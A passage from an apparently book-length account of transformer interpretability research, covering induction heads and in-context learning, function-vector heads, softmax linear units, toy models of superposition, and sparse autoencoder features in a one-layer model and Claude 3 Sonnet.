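The share of attention for "Quill" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + 3), or about 0.946. The OV circuit then copies the token the head attends to. If full attention would add 5 to the score of "Quill", the head adds about 4.7.

When no mark matches, the head attends mostly to the start marker. At "met", which hasn't occurred before, the start marker receives 87 per cent of the attention. The value at the start marker is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

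A one-layer model can't do this, because its key for "Quill" depends only on that word and its position, not on the word before it. It could attend from "Ada" to "Quill" only if it had learned from its training text that one often follows the other. An induction head can do so without having learned that the two words go together.

The algebra shows where the match comes from. Let e(Ada) and e(Quill) be the two embeddings and P the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If the other heads play no part, the stream at "Quill" after the first layer is e(Quill) + P e(Ada). The attention score is therefore:

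score = e(Ada)ᵀ W_QK e(Quill) + e(Ada)ᵀ W_QK P e(Ada)

In the example, the product of "Ada" with "Quill" is 0, and the product of "Ada" with itself is 6. The matrix W_QK P connects the two heads, and it has to give high scores when a token is compared with itself.

Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism in two ways. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which tokens usually follow others don't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, they calculated eigenvalues for the matching in the QK circuit and for the copying in the OV circuit. The induction heads had strongly positive values for both. This second test could have failed even though the researchers had picked out these heads partly for their high K-composition, because two strongly connected heads could also have had negative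 eigenvalues, and the mechanism requires positive ones.

Induction heads also show how an attention pattern can mislead. Someone who saw only the second layer would see that the head attended to "Quill", but not that it did so because of the "Ada" before it. Methods that measure the effect of small changes can also miss this dependence. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the key hardly alters the result, so the earlier "Ada" seems unimportant.

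The researchers later found an error in one of the paper's diagrams. Their software had calculated matrix size with a shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for size. In the original diagram, the only significant composition was K-composition with a single first-layer head. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The paper's account of the previous-token mechanism still holds, but the model is more complicated than the paper suggested.

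### What the equations leave out

MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Without understanding them, researchers can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads also exchange information with MLP layers. In a one-layer model with an MLP layer, path expansion still gives every token's effect on a neuron's input, and multiplying the unembedding by the MLP layer's output weights gives the neuron's effect on the scores. But the neuron is nonlinear, so researchers can't multiply through it and have to find out what it responds to.

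The models used layer normalization, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads from it, but the equations omit it. Most of its steps are fixed and can become part of the neighbouring matrices. The exception is a division by the spread of the numbers in the vector, which differs from text to text. This division scales all paths through the same layer by the same factor, so they remain comparable with one another, but not with paths through other layers.

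The paper also simplifies how models handle position. Its models add position information only when they calculate queries and keys, so it never enters the residual stream. Many newer models rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens, which puts an extra matrix between W_Qᵀ and W_K.

The equations also cover at most two layers. Elhage and colleagues reported that large models form induction heads through the same K-composition too, but deferred the evidence to their next paper.

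### How researchers analyse attention now

Fixing the attention patterns is still a standard step in drawing attribution graphs, which map how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. Researchers first replace the MLP layers with transcoders, small networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both then hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on the prompt. This makes the influence between features linear, as it was between tokens in 2021.

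The graphs also have the weakness of this step. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) admit in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that it makes the graphs useless for many prompts. In their example, a text mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't explain why the model had attended to that word.

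Kamath and colleagues apply W_QK to features to fill this gap. If the stream at each position is approximately a sum of feature directions fᵢ with activations zᵢ, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ)

The index i runs over the features at the current token, and j runs over those at the token it may attend to. For example, a pair with activations 2 and 1 and a product of 1.5 adds 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 to the score. The full formula also has terms for biases and for what the features don't capture.

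In the "Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the previous-token step, the heads that carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally" matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", as well as using position.

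This method explains scores but not the final shares of attention, which also depend on the scores of all the other tokens. Another difficulty is the number of feature pairs. Two positions with 100 active features each give 10,000 pairs, and *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that a head's attention may depend on the balance between many of them.

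Features have also clarified the eigenvalue tests. In a July 2025 update from Anthropic, Olah explained that he and his colleagues had relied on eigenvalues because they couldn't yet extract features. Described in terms of features, a copying head turns a feature for X into one that makes the model output X, and a previous-token head turns it into one for "the previous token was X". Eigenvalues can still be informative. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend when two things fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow", and others that attend when they don't. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the first kind and mostly negative for the second.

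*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for examining an attention head on many texts at once. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku applies induction to rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would copy a word. Separating the OV circuit from the circuit that does the matching shows that only the matching differs from ordinary induction.

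Another head did three apparently unrelated things. It linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776, linked the pieces of long words, and attended from one line break to an earlier one. The features correctly explained individual examples, but they also suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986. By June 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a site for exploring the insides of models, offered HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

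Researchers increasingly doubt that a single head is the right unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that can extend over several heads. One piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together produced much of the attention to recent tokens across the heads of one layer. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference. Even the clearest previous-token head in the model gave only about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token.

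Experiments with known answers support the same conclusion. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on data with several independent parts. The models represented these parts separately in the residual stream but didn't necessarily use separate heads to update them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) tries to separate such mixed functions by replacing a layer's heads with a much larger number of simpler ones, only a few of which are active for each token. These alternatives still use the division from 2021. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply their query and key pieces together to find where the model attends, and study what it copies through W_OV.

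## Do induction heads account for learning from context?

Anthropic's first circuits paper explained two-layer models too small for practical use, so its value depended on whether the findings also held in larger ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues first tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022). They searched models with up to 13 billion parameters for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Every model with more than one layer had them.

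Olsson and colleagues also made the bolder suggestion that, even in large models, induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use the text it is given without any change to its weights. They considered this ability relevant to safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to predict.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt shows a few examples of a task and the model then handles a new case. Olsson and colleagues measured something more general: how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so better predictions mean lower loss. Their score is:

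in-context learning score = average loss at token 500 − average loss at token 50

If the loss is 0.4 lower at token 500 than at token 50, the model assigns about 1.5 times as much probability to the correct token at token 500, on a geometric average.

Once training had passed an early stage, the drop was about 0.4 in nearly every model, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Changing the two positions made little difference. The large models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues found it strange that the drop was so similar across models. The similarity is also a reason to be careful with the score, which can't capture everything people mean by learning from context if it is as high for a toy model as for a large one.

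The study covered 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. The six large ones all had MLP layers and ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers had 200 training snapshots of each small model, but only 14 or 15 of each large one.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined an induction head by its behaviour, because heads in models with MLP layers couldn't be fully reverse-engineered. The test repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens several times and measured how much attention each head gave to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. An induction head also had to raise the model's score for predicting the token it attended to.

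A head can pass this test without using the mechanism the group worked out in 2021. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position right after it.

### The abrupt change in training

The models acquired most of their in-context learning in a short period early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, though the paper elsewhere gives 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Before this period, the loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. Afterwards, it was about 0.4 lower. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

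The researchers compared predictions before and after the change on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. Because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs", they got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", which is the mistake an induction head would make.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form, using a simplified task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the head's appearance. The time a head takes to appear grows with the square of the text's length. These results help explain how induction heads emerge, but not how much a large model relies on them.

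### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads do most of the in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
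| Switching heads off | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |
| Some heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | plausibility only |
| The known mechanism should help | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models look alike | – | – | analogy only |

The researchers rated only two of the six lines of evidence higher for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something. They rated the evidence from switching heads off as strong in small models with MLP layers too. They rated the argument from the known mechanism as strong in small models and medium in large ones, since a head that copies what came next the first time must help when text repeats.

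The timing may instead reflect models learning to combine heads from different layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. Larger models have more heads and so more room for other combinations. The constant score may also hide later changes, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, which makes a further drop of 0.4 harder to achieve.

To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the previous token, which normally requires an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues supplied the information directly, by blending each key with the one before it:

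new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the text "Ada Quill met Ada", the key at "Quill" now includes part of the key for "Ada", so a head can attend from the last "Ada" to "Quill" with only one layer. If induction heads drive the improvement, it should now appear in a one-layer model and appear sooner in a two-layer model, and both happened. This is better evidence than the timing alone, although blended keys also make it easier to learn other patterns that depend on two neighbouring tokens. The researchers reported the experiment only for models with one or two layers.

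The best evidence in the paper comes from ablations, in which the researchers switched off one head at a time. As in the 2021 paper, they kept the attention patterns fixed at their values from a normal run, then replaced one head's output with zeros and measured the change in the score. In the small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

Ablation, which tests a head by removing it, has several weaknesses. If two heads do the same job, removing one may have little effect. The test holds attention patterns fixed, so removing the previous-token head doesn't stop the induction head from attending to the right place, and the test underestimates the previous-token head's contribution. In a model with MLP layers, removing a head can also disrupt neurons for which it had no meaningful role. Removing most of the other heads even seemed to increase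 in-context learning, probably because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more room for context to help. The researchers didn't run the ablations on the large models. The compute required grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model ten times as large takes about 21 times as much compute to test.

For the largest model, they offered examples instead. One of its induction heads also attended to the right words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. The head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with about 25 per cent if it had spread its attention evenly over the four types. A head that matches kinds of things as well as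 exact words could help with few-shot tasks, where the same words seldom recur. But these were a few selected heads, and nobody had measured how much the model depended on them.

Two outside researchers added replications to the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that his group had replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with simple rules. Always attending to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of what the previous-token head contributed. For the induction head, exact matching recovered about 65 per cent, and matching pairs of tokens as well raised this to about 75 per cent. Even in a toy model, these matching rules left out about a quarter of the head's contribution. Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organizations had trained.

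### Function-vector heads

Copying can't explain every few-shot task. If a prompt pairs words with their opposites and ends with "hot", the answer "cold" may not appear anywhere in it. Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, found that models can represent the task itself as a vector, now called a function vector, which certain attention heads carry.

To identify these heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples of prompts for that task, which made the examples useless. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced the head's output with the average and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer rose. A large rise means that the head carries information about the task.

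Yin and Steinhardt then compared the two kinds of head in 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed the 1 to 20 per cent of heads that ranked highest on one score or the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average rather than with zeros, which disturbs the rest of the model less. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500.

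Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. However, the top function-vector heads typically have higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, removing heads of one kind but sparing any that ranked in the top 2 per cent for the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot.

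The difference in loss, by contrast, depended more on induction heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper therefore comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

It may also explain part of an earlier result. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing a few induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32 per cent on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the loss in such studies came from removing heads that do both jobs.

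Olsson and colleagues had suggested that some heads both copy random text and match abstract patterns. A defender of the 2022 hypothesis could object that the second test spares the heads that are good at both, so it is stronger evidence against plain copying than against the broader idea. But in seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both scores, so the most important function-vector heads are mostly not the strongest induction heads.

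### Does one kind of head grow out of the other?

Induction heads may still matter during training. In seven models from the Pythia series, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise with the induction heads and kept rising after they had formed. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but the researchers saw no heads change in the other direction.

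Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Another possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and look less like induction heads as they gain other functions. However, function-vector heads with little induction behaviour also proved important, which is evidence against this second explanation.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested the developmental link by ignoring the training loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted, which removed the training signal for copying. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and didn't go through the abrupt change, but they still learned few-shot tasks whose answers weren't in the prompt. The abrupt change is therefore not necessary for learning these tasks. Some induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't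 rule out that weak ones help.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the reverse. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters and added short sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, to the training text. With this added text, induction heads appeared in earlier layers of the two smaller models. But few-shot performance didn't consistently improve, and on tests similar to Yin and Steinhardt's, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text.

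Removing the top induction heads from the models trained on natural text lowered their scores on these tests by 15 to 23 per cent. Removing random heads lowered the scores of the two larger models by about 4 per cent but raised the smallest model's score by 17 per cent, so the measurements are noisy. Sabry and Belz ranked the heads by induction score alone, so some of the damage may again come from heads that do both jobs. The models trained with inserted copies lost less, apparently because they had learned to copy in several redundant places. A strong induction score therefore doesn't show that a model needs the head.

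### Results from 2026

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in three models in the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary transformer, another started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and the third ran a block of layers twice in each pass. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the difference in loss.

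They also measured the loss at each position after removing 9 per cent of the heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions as well as late ones, and beyond a certain position the damage stayed about the same. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another therefore hides much of that damage. In the ordinary transformer, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for late tokens, although the difference in loss seems to favour induction heads. In the other two models, induction heads eventually mattered more. How much induction heads contribute to learning from context thus depends partly on the model's design.

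Attention heads may not be the whole explanation. In eight small public models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared the effect of removing the strongest induction head with that of removing the MLP block in the same layer. On a test of copying, removing the MLP block lowered the score about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP block is much larger than one head, so the comparison is uneven, but it supports the 2022 paper's caution about models with MLP layers.

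### The claim after four years

The evidence still suggests that induction heads contribute to performance on few-shot tasks, especially in small models and in those that reuse layers. It doesn't support the claim that they account for most of that performance in ordinary models with more than a billion parameters. Induction heads remain important for the broader measure that Olsson and colleagues used, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the improvement in a large model.

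This gives limited support to the 2021 decision to start with toy transformers. The researchers worked out a mechanism by hand in a two-layer model, and the behaviour it predicts appeared in models thousands of times larger, including some from other developers. The toy models couldn't show how much a larger model would depend on that mechanism. To find out, researchers had to remove heads from larger models, and the largest model in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison had 7 billion parameters.

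## Why did single neurons fail in language models, and what replaced them?

The work on induction heads mostly avoided the MLP layers. Anthropic's researchers had tried to read those layers one neuron at a time, as the Clarity team had read InceptionV1, but this was difficult because most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic. In one small model, a single neuron fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

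The researchers first tried to build transformers whose neurons were easier to interpret. When that didn't work well enough, they stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit of analysis and trained a second network to find features in an existing model's activations. In 2025 they began to trace how these features influence one another on a single prompt.

### A redesigned neuron

Matrix products explained attention heads, but they can't be carried through the nonlinearity in an MLP layer, so the researchers had to understand the neurons themselves. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the network to make the neurons easier to understand.

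In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron applies a fixed function to its own total, whatever the other neurons are doing. Elhage and colleagues replaced that function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax, which also divides up attention, gives each neuron in the layer a share that depends on its total. The shares add up to 1, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. The totals (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A vector with all its strength in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The researchers wanted to discourage networks from spreading a feature over many neurons.

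SoLU alone made the neurons look much clearer, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a normalization step after SoLU restored the performance. The researchers trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and each did about as well as an ordinary model of the same size.

To compare the neurons, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each of 600 neurons without knowing which design it came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 per cent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the 64-layer model. The researchers didn't know why, though larger models may represent ideas that take more than two minutes to recognize.

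SoLU also gave the group its first good view of what MLP neurons do at different depths. Early neurons often represent what a token means in context. Three of them fire for the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fires for the English word. In the middle layers, one neuron fires for numbers only when they count people. Late neurons turn words back into tokens. One fires at "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps the model write "nappies".

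The extra normalization can undo part of SoLU's effect. It rescales a vector to a standard size, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk because it was spread over many neurons can regain its strength. One author checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after the normalization than before it. The check was informal and he knew which examples came from which stage, but the result fits the suspicion that the models were passing hidden features through SoLU. Someone who looked only at the neurons that were easy to interpret could wrongly believe that they had found all the model's features.

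The researchers also later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability, because it was based only on a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron that fires strongly for only one thing can fire weakly for many others.

### Five features in two dimensions

The models' performance had recovered once features could be hidden again. Elhage and colleagues treated this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, the idea from *Zoom In* that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Three months later, the group published a direct demonstration of it.

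Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used a tiny network and invented the features themselves, so they knew exactly what it had to represent. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list to m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to restore it:

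h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed list, and b contains the biases. Training minimizes the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance Iᵢ of its feature:

loss = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When every feature is always active, the network gives each of the m most important features its own direction and ignores the rest. As features become active less often, it represents more of them by letting their directions overlap.

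With five equally important features, two dimensions and each feature active 5 per cent of the time, training produces a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. Suppose for simplicity that the five vectors have length 1 and the biases are zero. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the network calculates:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
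|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | cos 72° ≈ 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | cos 144° ≈ −0.81 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two larger errors because they are negative. The two remaining errors of 0.31 give a total squared error of about 0.19. A network that kept two features and ignored the other three would have a squared error of 0 for each feature it kept and 1 for each it ignored, or 0.6 on average. When one feature is active at a time, the pentagon's squared error is therefore about a third as large.

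Without the ReLU, the pentagon's squared error would be about 1.5. Shortening the vectors would reduce it only to 0.6, the same error as ignoring three of the five features. A purely linear network therefore gains nothing from superposition.

Training also produces a slight negative bias, which reduces the unwanted 0.31, and lengthens the vectors a little to compensate. A bias large enough to remove the 0.31 completely would also remove weak activations of features that were present.

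Sparsity matters because two active features can interfere badly. If features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, each lowers the other's output to 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive but has the strongest output, 0.62. When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more of the five are active together on only about 2 per cent of inputs. If each were active half the time, this would rise to 81 per cent, making the pentagon a bad choice.

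In another experiment, the researchers showed that a toy network can calculate absolute values while its features are in superposition, so networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. The researchers suggested that a real network may behave like a noisy version of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition, but it doesn't show how much superposition a language model contains. Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear what carries over to real networks. They suspect that the geometric shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model, whose features were independent of one another and, in the pentagon example, equally important and equally common.

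### Why cleaner neurons weren't enough

The group could now try to prevent superposition during training, or leave the model alone and recover the features afterwards. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up on prevention. Co-author Brian Chen trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which leaves no room for superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

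Chen's explanation needs only one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise splits its prediction equally among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing overlaps.

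This argument concerns models that have few active neurons. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which have few connections, later produced cleaner neurons but required much more computation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues turned to dictionary learning, an older technique that describes each piece of data as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They used a simple version of it, the sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activation vector x and calculates:

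f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which calculates how active each feature is. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to approximate x. The directions are the columns of W_d, and each has length 1. Training minimizes the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should learn.

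A small example shows why the penalty leads to few active features. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could copy them perfectly with two features, one for each neuron, for a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7 (with λ = 1). It could also copy them perfectly with one feature whose direction is (0.6, 0.8) and whose activation is 5, for a penalty of only 5. If the model often activates those two neurons in that proportion, the autoencoder will tend to learn the single direction.

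The sparsity penalty can also produce misleading features. If the model has two separate features that often occur together, a single dictionary feature for the combination still incurs a smaller penalty. In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics and physics. They considered whether the penalty had created these features, but they expected at least some to be real. A model with a specific feature for "the" in physics texts can predict the next noun more precisely than one that adds up separate predictions for "the" and for physics.

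The researchers worried that more elaborate methods of dictionary learning might recover information that is in the activations but that the model itself cannot use. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

Other researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models at the same time as Anthropic or earlier. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already used one to find a large set of features in a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on this method while Anthropic was still treating it as one of several. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben partly replicated Sharkey's result. Smith and Cunningham extended the approach to a six-layer model, and Cunningham and colleagues published a manuscript with findings similar to Anthropic's. Cunningham later co-authored Anthropic's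 2024 study.

### Features in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on about 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

One feature in that dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron corresponds to this feature. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and the feature's direction involves at least 27 neurons. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

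The feature also misses some Arabic. It doesn't fire on several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another feature fires instead.

The researchers chose such examples because they are easy to check. To judge typical features, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, to avoid the problem with the SoLU study. On a scale up to 14, the median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The difference is large, but it rests on one person's judgement of a fairly small sample.

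An automated test supported his conclusion. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used it to guess which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

The features might reflect patterns in the training text rather than what the model has learned. To check this, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another dictionary on the result. They could make little sense of its features, apart from those for single tokens. They also compared the original model with one trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

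Bricken and colleagues felt least able to say how much of the layer the features explain. To estimate this, they replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the layer's contribution to prediction survived. With 4,096 features, 79 per cent survived, and with 131,072 features, 94.5 per cent did. The researchers warn that the 79 per cent figure doesn't mean they understood that much of the layer. Some features were hard to interpret, and each further gain is likely to require many more features than the last.

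Larger dictionaries also split features into more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. But splitting also makes it harder to say how many features a model has, or whether there is a definite number.

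Nanda, by then outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that the core results seemed to hold and that 92 per cent of his features were spread over more than ten neurons. But more than half of his features fired very rarely, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. He couldn't work out what that direction meant.

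### From a toy to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues thought a dictionary for a large model might cost more to train than the model itself. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that they had trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic was then selling. To keep the cost down, they studied only the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features.

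They also treated the problem as Anthropic treats the training of language models, and measured how the loss fell as they spent more computation. The regular relation they found helped them choose the size of the dictionary and the length of training. Many features in the larger dictionaries were "dead", which means that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left |
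|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Many of the features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

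Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It fired when a variable called "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. It also fired when a program divided by zero or added text to a number.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the model uses a feature by fixing the feature's activation at an artificial value and letting the model continue, a procedure called steering. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, known as Golden Gate Claude.

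The demonstration set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside its normal range. It shows that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. The experiments with code are more informative because they test a specific role. When the researchers strongly raised the error feature on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the fault. Using a feature for addition, they made the model claim that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. These experiments also used extreme values, and some of the effects depended on the exact prompt.

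The features were mostly distinct from individual neurons. Of those tested in the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus could also explain 100 random features significantly better, on average, than 100 random neurons.

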